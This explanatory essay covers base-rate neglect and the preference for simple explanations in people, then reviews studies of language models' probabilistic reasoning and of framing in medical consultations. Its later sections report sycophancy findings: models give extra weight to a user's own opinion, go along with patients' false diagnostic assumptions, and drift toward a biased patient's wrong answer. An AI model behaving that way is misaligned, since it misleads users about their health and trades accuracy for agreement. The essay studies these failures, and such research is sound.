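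In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked participants to diagnose an alien patient with two symptoms. The patient could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two diseases that each caused one. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease.

That is often reasonable. If two unrelated diseases each affect 1 person in 100, only 1 in 10,000 will have both, so a single disease that affects 1 in 1,000 is ten times as probable. But Lombrozo also told people how common the diseases were, and they didn't accept the two-disease explanation until the figures favored it by about four to one. At three to one, they still tended to choose an explanation that would be wrong three times in four. Choosing the simple but improbable explanation also tended to make people overestimate how common the single disease was.

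In Lombrozo's last experiment, people chose the complex explanation when the information about probability clearly favored it. She concluded that people use simplicity to estimate priors when they have no clear figures. Later research suggests that people don't always prefer simplicity. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that simple explanations usually have higher priors but often fit the data less well, so people have some reason to prefer either kind. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two independent effects. The preference was weaker when a single effect needed both causes together, and in a third arrangement people preferred the complex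 explanation.

### How common is base-rate neglect?

Jonathan Koehler (a different Koehler) argued in 1996 that psychologists had exaggerated base-rate neglect. On his reading of the evidence, people rarely ignore base rates completely, and how much they use them depends on the problem. For example, in *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) repeated the engineers and lawyers experiment but had participants draw the descriptions at random themselves, and the participants' answers came closer to Bayes' rule.

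The way numbers are presented in a problem can matter even more. In a 1978 study, 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard estimated the probability that someone who tested positive for a disease had it. The disease affected 1 person in 1,000, and the test had a false positive rate of 5%. Almost half of them said 95%, and only 11 gave the correct answer of about 2%.

The problem is much easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single population. Out of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the others also test positive. So about 1 in 51 people with a positive result has the disease. The counts already include the base rate, so people don't have to remember to multiply by it. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people 15 problems like this and found that they reasoned correctly in about 16% of cases with percentages and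 46% with natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a similar improvement but lower averages, 4% and 24%. Most people still got the answer wrong in the easier format, so the wording of the problems can't be the whole explanation.

Another complaint is that the classic problems mostly use low base rates, as *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) notes. Stengård and colleagues (2022) tested a much wider range and found base-rate neglect there too, but one group of participants ignored the base rate almost entirely, while another took almost full account of it.

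Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, found a similar spread. In one experiment, participants saw a picture of a bag of red and blue chips. Some drew a bar chart of how probable they thought each possible proportion of red chips was, and the others received a ready-made chart. They all then saw five chips from the bag, four of them red, and drew a chart of their updated beliefs. The charts let the researchers work out how much weight each person had given to the prior and to the chips.

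Of the people who had estimated the prior themselves, 44% gave it less than a tenth of the proper weight. Among those who had received the prior, 26% did so, and 41% gave it at least nine-tenths of the proper weight. Oddly, people were more likely to ignore their own estimate than someone else's, which suggests that stating a base rate explicitly helps. Many participants also gave too little weight to the chips, an error psychologists call conservatism.

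Experts reasoning about familiar cases do better than the classic experiments might suggest, but they are inconsistent. In *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026) gave eight clinical scenarios to surgeons who treat bones, joints and muscles. Each scenario had four possible responses, ranked by how closely they followed Bayes' rule. Of 1,044 responses, 29% were fully Bayesian, 8.6% ignored the prior, and most were in between. Of the 142 surgeons, 85% chose a fully Bayesian response at least once, but none did so in all eight scenarios.

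The surgeons did worst on a case involving a possible fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. A CT scan was positive, but a fracture had been improbable beforehand, and only 11% of the surgeons gave that low prior its proper weight. The researchers think their results probably overstate how well surgeons in general reason, because most of the participants were experienced academics and the wording of the Bayesian options may have hinted that they were correct. Recognizing a good answer in a list is also easier than coming up with one.

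### Can explanatory judgement make people more accurate?

Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach published evidence in 2015 that people's judgements about explanation affect how they update their probabilities. In one task, participants knew what was in each of two urns and watched someone draw balls from one of them. After each draw, they rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and how probable it was that the balls came from that urn. Their probabilities departed from Bayes' rule, and their ratings of the explanations helped predict how they departed from it.

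According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2016 paper by Douven found that the participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate, as measured by a standard scoring rule. This is the best evidence from experiments with people, rather than computer simulations, that a liking for good explanations can help.

But these participants were only more accurate than other participants. Someone who knew what was in the urns and applied Bayes' rule correctly would have had the best expected score. If many participants underreacted to the balls, as many of Howe's did to the chips, giving extra credit to the better explanation may have offset this conservatism and moved them closer to Bayes' rule. The two urns were also equally probable at the start, so preferring the urn that better fit the balls couldn't lead anyone to the less probable one.

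### When it helps and when it harms

As in the medical example, the hypothesis that fits the evidence better is still less probable if its rival was more common to begin with by a larger factor. The witness's report is four times as likely if the cab was blue, but there are more than five times as many green cabs, so the cab was probably green. If more than a fifth of the cabs were blue, the cab would probably have been blue.

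Judging by fit is therefore fairly safe when the candidates are about equally common, or when one of them makes the evidence much more likely than the others do. It is also safer when people's sense of what is plausible comes from long experience of similar cases, because base rates then influence their judgment somewhat even if nobody mentions them. It is riskiest when one candidate is far rarer than the others, or is just a more detailed version of another, as with Linda. Explaining only one of the candidates adds to the risk.

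Even when people are right to choose the best explanation, they may be too confident in it. If 30% of the cabs were blue, someone who ignored the base rate would correctly say that the cab was probably blue, but would put the probability at 80% instead of 63%. The probability would be 80% only if half the cabs were blue.

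## How language models handle probabilities stated in the question

People who ignore the base rate in the cab problem usually have all the numbers they need. Researchers have tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on many similar problems. Recent models solve them almost perfectly when the question states the numbers and lets them calculate before answering. Some do much worse when they have to answer immediately or when the question doesn't call for a calculation.

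### Where to find a model's probability

There are at least three ways to measure the confidence of a language model's answer to a question such as whether a patient has pneumonia. A model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and choosing among them, so we can ask the question and read the probability of "yes" as the next token. We can also ask the model to state a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer.

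The next-word probability is the easiest to misread. Developers first train a model to predict text, and how often a disease's name comes next in text can differ from how often the disease turns up in a clinic. Published case reports, for example, favor unusual diseases.

In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested the first two methods on the records of 660 hospital patients. Physicians who reviewed the charts had found that 43% of the patients had sepsis, 16% had an arrhythmia and 11% had heart failure. The researchers turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked two models about each diagnosis. They measured how well the resulting probabilities separated patients who had the condition from those who didn't, on a scale where 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Next-word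 probabilities scored 49.9 and stated percentages scored 50.9. The next-word probabilities ranged only from 32.3% to 33.7% across patients.

The percentages the models stated could also be far from the true frequencies. For heart failure, one model, Llama 3 70B, was off by 77 percentage points on average. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, the gap fell to 1 point. A patient's sex can't be informative enough to explain that improvement, so the model may have started giving nearly everyone a figure close to 11%, which would match the overall frequency without distinguishing one patient from another.

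A conventional statistical classifier trained on the same records did better on all three diagnoses. Both language models are old, so we can't infer much about current systems from their scores. But in any model, the probability of a word is a different quantity from the probability of a diagnosis.

### Base rates supplied as numbers

The hospital records didn't include base rates, so the models had to supply their own. Stating the base rate in the question makes it easier to tell whether a model can use it. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) used 20 newly written scenarios that each gave a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and the accuracy of a test, then asked how probable it was that someone with a positive result was a true case. Jhang published the plan for the main study before collecting its data.

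Jhang used two levels of accuracy. The first test catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so the correct answers for the three base rates are 8.33%, 50% and 79.41%. The second catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%, which makes the correct answers 13.91%, 64% and 87.27%. Someone who ignored the base rate and always answered 90% for the first test would be off by 44 percentage points on average.

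The models' answers were off by between 0.002 and 0.022 points. For most models, that is about the error from rounding the correct answers to two decimal places. The models included recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a home computer. Stating the problem in natural frequencies, which helps people a great deal, made no noticeable difference because the models' answers were already almost exact. In a trial run, every direct answer had been within one point of the correct one, so Jhang dropped the planned hypothesis tests for this part and only described the results.

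The scenarios were new, so the models can't have memorized the answers, but they may have recognized the type of problem. A base rate, a detection rate and a false alarm rate are standard in textbook exercises, and a model trained on thousands of these can probably pick the right formula. The models were prompted to answer directly, without using tools, but to put the percentage on the last line, which still left room to write out the calculation first.

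### Stories and quick answers

Jhang's later experiments show how much room to reason may matter. In one exploratory experiment, five models read eight problems with the numbers embedded in a short story, then gave a single estimate. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, which works through a problem at length before answering, missed by 0.07 points on average. The other four answered without reasoning first and missed by 11 points (Gemma 4 26B), 16 (GPT-4o mini), 24 (Nemotron 3.5) and 26 (Qwen3-8B). These figures are averages over five answer scales, only one of which ran from 0 to 100.

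Qwen3-8B had missed by only 0.02 points in the main study. But the stories weren't retellings of the earlier scenarios, and the short answer format had changed too, so the comparison doesn't establish that the story hid the base rate from the model. A follow-up, which Jhang also registered in advance, suggests that the format matters a lot. Four models missed by 5.05 points on average when they answered directly and by 0.76 points when the prompt told them to write out the arithmetic. One of the four used about 10 tokens per answer when it answered directly and 265 when it wrote out the arithmetic.

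Telling models to think about updating did not reliably make their estimates more accurate. In the exploratory experiment, one prompt asked for a starting figure, the shift due to the evidence, and a final estimate, each on its own line. This reduced Nemotron's average error from 24 points to 17, but the other three models that answered without reasoning did worse, with GPT-4o mini's error rising from 16 points to 25. Models seem to benefit from doing the calculation rather than from naming its parts.

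Some of the wrong answers resemble the ones people give. On the scale from 0 to 100, Qwen3-8B's answer matched one of the three percentages in the question in 14 of 32 cases. The most common human answer to the cab problem similarly repeats the witness's 80%. Jhang avoids calling this copying. In another experiment, four models had to answer on a scale from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, where a percentage from the question would rarely fit. Matches fell from 31% of answers to less than 2%, but the average error rose by about 7 points, so if the models had been copying, preventing it did not make them calculate the answer instead.

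Asking these models for more guesses did not help either. When Jhang asked them for five estimates with a weight for each, their average error rose from 5.05 points to 10.51, even though averaging several guesses from one person can be more accurate than taking the first.

Errors of this size can change which conclusion a system reports. Jhang also gave four models problems with three possible answers, exactly one of which had to be true. The models' probabilities were off by 7 to 9 points on average. They gave the highest probability to the correct option in about 80% of cases, so a system that reported only its top answer would have been wrong about 20% of the time.

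### Probabilities that contradict each other

Everyday questions rarely include a base rate and a false alarm rate. Without these rates, there may be no correct figure to compare a model's answer with, but we can still check whether its answers are consistent with each other.

Jhang wrote 20 character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. One describes Tomasz, who is 34, spends nearly every weekend hiking with a camera and a field guide, and lists every bird species he has seen. Models estimated the probability that he drives a long-haul truck, and the probability that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. The second probability should never be higher than the first. In one condition, the model judged each statement in a separate conversation, so it couldn't see its other answers. In the other, it judged the statements together.

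The last two columns of the table show how many points higher, on average, the probability of the combined statement was than that of its less likely part. A positive number means the rule was broken.

| Model | Average error on base-rate problems | Excess, asked separately | Excess, asked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.002 | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.002 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
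| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.002 | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.002 | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.003 | +9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.022 | +13.0 | −2.8 |

The model gpt-oss-120b committed the conjunction fallacy despite its near-perfect arithmetic, possibly because arithmetic helps only when a question calls for it. A question about Tomasz's job contains no numbers to combine, so the model has to estimate from the description, and the birdwatching club fits that description very well. The stronger models mostly avoided the error on average, though an average below zero doesn't rule out violations on particular items.

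Asking about the statements together brought the average excess below zero for every model. We can't tell whether the models applied the rule or only kept related numbers consistent because they generated them together. Asking about the statements separately is closer to ordinary use. A patient who asks about one possible illness today and another next week, in a new conversation, may get two answers that can't both be right.

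*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 directly with people. It used data from an earlier study in which Americans, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, judged the chances that Biden or Trump would win particular states and combinations of states. The researchers gave GPT-5 the age, gender, education and home state of each of 553 participants and had it play that person. They told it to give first impressions, as if it didn't know the election result.

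The people broke the conjunction rule in 58.5% of the relevant judgements, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. They broke the matching rule about "or", that "A or B" can't be less probable than A alone, at almost the same rates (57.5% for people and 18.7% for GPT-5). The people's errors were also more extreme. In more than a third of their conjunction errors, they rated the combination as more probable than either of its parts, which GPT-5 almost never did.

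A simpler rule is that if only Biden or Trump can win a state, their chances of winning it should add up to 100%. People's estimates missed this total by about 25 percentage points on average, while GPT-5's missed it by a few thousandths of a point.

The design of the experiment may explain part of the contrast. GPT-5 answered the questions about single states first, with access to only its seven most recent answers. Its figure for Trump in Ohio was therefore still available when it estimated Biden's chances there. By the time it reached most of the combinations, its single-state figures were no longer available, much as in Jhang's separate condition.

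The personas that broke the conjunction rule more also broke the "or" rule more, with a correlation of 0.97. Among people, the correlation was close to zero. Imannezhad and colleagues suspect that a single mechanism produces both of GPT-5's errors, and it could be as simple as subtraction. Suppose GPT-5 breaks the conjunction rule by putting the chance that Trump wins both Ohio and Michigan at 35%, but the chance that he wins Michigan at 30%. If it then subtracts that 35% from 100% to get the chance that Biden wins Ohio or Michigan, the answer is 65%. This breaks the "or" rule, because it is lower than the 70% chance that Biden wins Michigan.

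GPT-5 had information about the election's outcome, but its answers didn't just repeat the results, since it gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won. Asking for an ordinary voter's first impressions may have made its answers less consistent. Consistency is also only a minimum requirement. As Imannezhad and colleagues point out, a model's answers could follow every rule of probability and still mislead us by putting the chance of rain in London in December at 10%.

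### The original Linda problem and an edited copy

A model can also do well on a famous test because the test was in its training data. The Linda problem has been in print since the early 1980s, usually with the correct answer and an explanation, so it must appear many times in that data.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, studied Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe built to make fast decisions inside other software. Jev receives a question with a list of options and returns its choice and a probability for each option, rather than text. The researchers gave it the original Linda problem 500 times, and it always answered correctly. They then gave it an edited version 500 times, which also asked whether someone was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group, and Jev got it wrong every time.

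Jev's confidence was just as high when it was wrong. On the original problem, it gave the correct option an average probability of about 90%, and on the edited one it gave the incorrect option more than 97%. Its answer never changed when the question was repeated, so using the spread of repeated answers to measure its uncertainty would have shown no uncertainty.

The contrast comes from repeated answers to only two questions, so the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 answers to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of these 15,000 answers. Although this is close to chance, Jev wasn't guessing, since it was always right in eleven scenarios and always wrong in nine. It also did better when the combined statement came second (52% right) than when it came first (40%). In two scenarios, reversing the order changed its answers from always wrong to always right.

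Familiarity is the obvious explanation for its perfect score on the original. Jhang mentions an earlier experiment on other models, from 2024, that supports this. Those models made fewer errors on a modified Linda task when researchers replaced the words that trigger the stereotype with meaningless strings. This suggests that particular words can prompt the error as well as the correct answer.

But familiarity can't be the only explanation. The researchers also edited three verbal puzzles that have tempting wrong answers, and Jev got all three edited versions right in all 500 attempts. It had presumably never seen the eleven scenarios it always got right, either. The 30 scenarios differed in subject, wording, grammar and language, so we can't tell which differences made some easier. Imperatrice and colleagues say their results don't establish that Jev memorized the original.

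Jev's lack of written working may also matter. Writing out the steps might lead a model to apply the conjunction rule, while a model that has to choose immediately depends more on whether the question resembles those it has learned to answer. This would fit Jhang's results for models that answered without doing the arithmetic, but nobody has tested it on Jev.

The strongest models' performance in Jhang's study is harder to attribute to familiarity, because Jhang wrote new base-rate scenarios and character sketches for it. Their performance is also a big change in a short time. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-3 committed the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem itself, and in 2024 Shenxiong Li and Huaxia Rui found that language models sometimes reasoned like Bayesians and sometimes by resemblance.

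### What tests of explanation reward

In Jhang's base-rate problems, unlike in most tests of how well models explain things, the correct answer follows from numbers in the question. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on abduction in language models up to February 2026. Following Lipton, they divide abduction into generating hypotheses and selecting one. The most common kind of benchmark tests only selection. The model is given some observations and a few candidate explanations, and must choose the best or most plausible one.

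ART is a well-known benchmark in which the model reads two observations from an everyday story and chooses the hypothesis that better connects them. Other benchmarks use medical cases, such as DDXPlus, in which a model ranks possible diagnoses given a patient's findings. The everyday tests leave the background knowledge unstated, so in practice they give no base rates. Their scoring then depends on which explanation people find plausible.

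That is a reasonable way to test common sense, and people's sense of what is plausible already includes some knowledge of what is common. But such a test can't show whether a model always picks the loveliest explanation or the most probable one. If the explanation people like best is usually also the most probable, both methods will get nearly the same score. To tell them apart, a benchmark would need cases like the rare disease and the common illness, where the two methods give different answers and the number of patients with each condition is known.

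A model could even score well by repeating human errors that psychologists have documented. People in Lombrozo's experiments preferred a single disease as an explanation over a pair of diseases that was three times as probable. If a benchmark's answer key were based on judgements like these, a model that followed the frequencies would lose points.

Salimi and colleagues consider many of the existing benchmarks shallow, and warn that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model is really reasoning about explanations. Researchers also disagree about how good models are at abduction, partly because they use the word for quite different tasks. One survey that Salimi and colleagues cite found abduction the easiest of the three main kinds of reasoning for language models, while another study found that models often struggle with it despite being good at deduction.

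One remedy they suggest is rewarding models during training for explanatory virtues in a broader sense than the benchmarks capture. This might well produce better explanations. Whether those explanations would also be more probable depends on the truth of Lipton's claim that loveliness is a guide to likeliness, and a benchmark without base rates can't test that claim.

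## When the wording of a prompt decides the hypothesis

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms often mention a diagnosis but rarely a base rate. Someone who finds a lump under her arm may ask how to treat lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, rather than what the lump could be. Framing is wording, order or emphasis in a prompt that makes one hypothesis prominent. An answer that changes with the framing isn't always a mistake, because people usually have reasons for what they say.

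### What a suggestion is worth

Suppose 1% of people with such a lump have lymphoma, and they are three times as likely as the others to name lymphoma, perhaps because they have also had fevers and looked up the combination. Of 10,000 people with a lump, 100 have lymphoma and 9,900 don't. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second name it, that is 30 people with lymphoma and 990 without. So 30 of the 1,020 people who name lymphoma have it, or about 3%.

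A model that ignored the suggestion would put the probability at 1%, which is too low. But a model that replied with a list of chemotherapy options would make a much bigger mistake, because most readers would take the list to mean that lymphoma is the likely cause. Even a probability of 50% would be justified only if people with lymphoma were 99 times as likely as the others to name it.

Some statements are that informative. If people with lymphoma were 300 times as likely as people without it to say that a doctor had diagnosed it, that statement would raise the probability of lymphoma from 1% to about 75%. A model should therefore respond very differently to "my doctor says it's lymphoma" and "I'm scared it's lymphoma".

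Framing misleads a model only when it changes the answer more than its value as evidence justifies. If a model changes its answer when the user expresses an opinion, researchers need to estimate how much the opinion should have counted before they can call the change an error.

### Measuring the excess

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, estimated this by asking each question in three versions. In the neutral version, a model read some evidence and gave the probability of an outcome. The second version added that a named person, such as Emma, believed the outcome would occur. In the third, the user held that belief instead ("I believe"). The opinion is the same in the last two versions, so the researchers attributed any change in probability between them to sycophancy, meaning agreement with someone because they are the user.

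In the tasks, none of which was medical, models predicted how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find a behavior acceptable.

The researchers measured changes in log odds. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the excess is

log(odds when the user believes it) − log(odds when someone else believes it)

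This scale suits evidence because a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the odds were before. In the lymphoma case, naming the disease triples the odds, which adds 1.1 to their natural logarithm. The last column of the table shows how the excess would change a probability of 50%.

| Model | Change when another person believes it | Further change when the user does | 50% would become |
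|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

All six models gave the user's opinion extra weight, but the amount varied widely. In the smallest model, the extra weight for "I believe" was slightly greater than the weight of the lymphoma patient's suggestion. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the user's opinion barely more weight than a stranger's. In a small additional test of Llama 3.2 3B, more confident wording raised the extra weight from 0.59 when the opinion began with "think" to 0.86 when it began with "pretty sure".

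The comparison with a stranger is a good but imperfect control. As Atwell and colleagues point out, a prompt that mentions only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it, so some sycophancy could already be present in the second version. In medicine, the comparison could instead overstate sycophancy, because a patient can feel her own lump and a stranger can't, so her opinion should count for more.

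The researchers also checked whether each model's answers were consistent with Bayes' rule by asking for the prior and likelihoods separately, calculating the posterior they implied, and comparing it with the posterior the model stated. The user's opinion usually increased the error when the model had already overshot the calculated posterior and reduced it when the model had undershot. For GPT-4o mini, the typical error rose by about 10 percentage points in the first case and fell by about 10 in the second, so the average hardly changed. An average could therefore make sycophancy look harmless when it is only offsetting another error.

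However, the calculated posterior doesn't include the opinion as evidence, so a model that moved from 1% to 3% after a patient named lymphoma would be marked wrong. The comparison with a stranger is closer to what we want to know.

### Questions that take a diagnosis for granted

Patients often ask questions that a doctor would not answer as asked. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 examples from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply to patients. In each one, the clinician corrected a false assumption and answered a different question. One illustration, which the researchers wrote to resemble the real posts, is much like the case above. Someone finds a small bump under an arm and asks for the best lymphoma treatments. The doctor replies that lymphoma is quite rare and that the bump is probably a skin irritation, while a language model lists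 chemotherapy and radiation.

The researchers asked five models 100 of the real questions. GPT-5 judged whether each answer corrected a false assumption and whether it also gave the advice that the assumption made necessary. Its judgements matched physicians' judgements 93% of the time.

In its own answers, GPT-5 corrected a false assumption in 88% of cases but still went along with it in 73%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%. Three open models corrected the assumption in 50% to 72% of cases and went along with it in 74% to 80%.

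So the models often noticed the problem but answered as if they hadn't. Physicians examined ten of GPT-5's answers that included a correction, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. Even when the researchers told the models exactly which assumptions were false, GPT-5 went along with them in 60% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%.

This failure is different from getting a probability wrong. A model could correctly estimate a 3% chance of lymphoma, mention that it is unlikely, and then write a page about chemotherapy. A frightened reader would probably remember the page about chemotherapy rather than the estimate.

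We can't tell from the study how often a suggested diagnosis misled a model. Many of the false assumptions were about something else, such as urgency. In one example, a woman with diabetes and a red, injured toe asks how to take out a splinter, when she needs to see a doctor immediately. The physicians remarked that models fixated on a diagnosis the patient had named, but this was only an impression from reading answers. The researchers also didn't ask the models about the same symptoms without the false assumption, so we don't know how much the wording affected the answers.

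The selection of questions also matters, because the 1,103 examples are only about 3% of the 33,090 exchanges the researchers screened. A model that challenged every patient's assumptions would do very well on these questions but annoy or mislead most of the other patients. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect this with their dataset.

### Patients who insist on a wrong answer

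In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) tested the same cases with and without a suggested answer. They used 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had GPT-4o mini play the patient. In the standard version, the patient described the case accurately. In the biased version, the patient was convinced of a wrong answer and emphasized whatever supported it, while still mentioning the facts against it. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested had to choose one of four answers.

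In another version, the model held the conversation but a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the transcript and chose the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model holding the conversation | Standard patient | Biased patient | Standard patient, o1-mini decides | Biased patient, o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 85.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
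| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 78.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 78.3 | 65.8 |

The biased patient reduced accuracy by 7 to 39 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo ended up no better than random guessing. The two strongest models lost the least accuracy, so current models might lose even less, but the study tested only six models, all from 2024.

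Handing the decision to o1-mini recovered about 90% or more of the lost accuracy for five of the models, and none of it for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis in general, since it also improved the results with standard patients. Even with o1-mini deciding, the biased patient's framing still lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points. For GPT-4o's conversations, the drop grew from 8.5 points to 12.4.

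When o1-mini also held the conversation, the biased patient lowered its score by only about 2 points. The damage therefore seems to happen partly during the conversation, before the final answer. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the first model reinforces the patient's story, and that some of that reinforcement remains in the transcript.

The patient's favorite answer was always wrong, which makes deference look worse than it would be in practice. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 45% and the patient's answer 35%. If patients' opinions are usually informative enough to double the odds of the answer they favor, the patient's answer should rise to about 52% and become the most probable. In this experiment, the model would be marked wrong for choosing that answer, even though its reasoning was good. A model that listens to patients will lose some accuracy when they are wrong,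 and an experiment in which they are never right can't show the benefit. But a weak suggestion should change only the close calls, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is unlikely to have had enough of those to lose 39 points.

The errors also tended to match what the patient believed, as 81% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors and 47% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's did. We would expect 33% if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong answers. That comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers chose the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's belief, and it would attract extra errors anyway. We don't know how many extra errors, because the researchers recorded the standard consultations only as right or wrong.

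Simply telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with biased patients by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to watch for the patient's bias had mixed results, from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 7.8. Zuo and colleagues describe their patient as a stress test and think ordinary patients, who are less stubborn, would probably reduce accuracy less.

### Which symptoms come first

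A patient can frame a consultation just by mentioning one symptom before another, even without having an opinion about the diagnosis. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 195 simulated patients, each with two equally severe conditions. Each patient had two consultations, one opening with findings from the first condition and the other with findings from the second. The model could ask up to 20 questions and was told that the patient might have more than one disease.

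In 65% of consultations, GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings came first, and in 32% it identified the other condition. It named both in only 17%. For Gemma-4, a smaller open model, the first two figures were 58% and 41%. Each condition's findings came first in one consultation and second in the other, so the gap can't be due to some conditions being easier to recognize.

The patient really had both conditions, so this differs from being misled by a false suggestion. The opening findings were real evidence, but the model had to ask for findings from the other condition. The gap is harder to excuse because, in the benchmark's main consultations, GPT-5.6 typically stopped after about seven questions when it could have asked more. When the researchers made it continue, it mostly added wrong diagnoses.

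In another experiment, the opening included two symptoms that both conditions could cause, instead of two that only the first could. This raised GPT-5.6's success with the second condition from 37% to 51% and hardly changed its success with the first. GPT-5.6 can evidently find a second condition if the opening includes symptoms that condition could cause.

Kesmen and colleagues suspect that models treat diagnoses as competing explanations, so that evidence for one counts against the other. That would be a mistake, since each patient had both conditions and the instructions allowed for that. They acknowledge that the experiment with shared symptoms can't confirm this, because a model that treated the diagnoses as separate could have produced the same result.

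Order seems to matter less when a model eventually sees all the evidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 evidence from trial transcripts of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models received each trial's evidence in three rounds, starting with either the evidence for conviction or the evidence for acquittal. Their decisions depended only partly on the order. In trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the large models' probabilities of guilt correlated moderately with a Bayesian calculation.

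These models didn't have to decide what to ask, and from the start they had only two possibilities to consider, guilt and innocence. Either difference could explain why order mattered more in the medical consultations. Nobody suggested a verdict to the models, so the experiment doesn't show how they respond to a suggestion outside medicine.

### Where the cases come from

The wording of a prompt should sometimes change the hypothesis, because it gives information about the base rate. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 cases from "Diagnosis Please", a quiz for radiologists in the journal *Radiology*. For each case, the model read the patient's history and a description of the images, then gave its leading diagnosis and two alternatives.

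When the prompt didn't say where the cases came from, the model's three diagnoses included the correct one in 64.9% of cases. When the prompt said that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases are more likely than usual, the figure rose to 70.2%. When the prompt told the model that it was a doctor in a primary care clinic, the figure fell to 59.9%.

One patient had pelvic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection. Without context, the model suggested pelvic inflammatory disease, which is much more common. When told that the case came from a quiz, it included actinomycosis in its answer.

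The fall in the third version isn't a failure of reasoning, because the prompt misinformed the model about where the patients came from, and someone who believed it should have given more weight to common diseases. The prompt didn't say that common diseases were likelier in primary care, so the model seems to have supplied that itself. We can't tell whether it adjusted by the right amount, because nobody calculated that amount. The quiz version mostly improved the alternative diagnoses. The leading diagnosis was correct in 60.2% of cases, compared with 57.8% without context, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

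The source of the cases matters just as much when we judge a diagnostic system by its score. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, seems at first to avoid many of the problems with framing because it gathers the evidence itself. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how several AI agents together question the patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. In results accompanying Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials.

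A debate among agents might well keep a system from settling on the first diagnosis that comes up. But these overall accuracy figures don't show how the system handles a patient who is convinced of the wrong diagnosis. Asking questions is no protection by itself, since all six models in Kesmen and colleagues' benchmark did worse when they had to interview the patient than when they received the full record.

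The journal's cases are also unusual. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported a score of up to 85% for an earlier version of the system on cases from the same journal. The Stack's article *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether this was "Finding zebras, not recognising horses".

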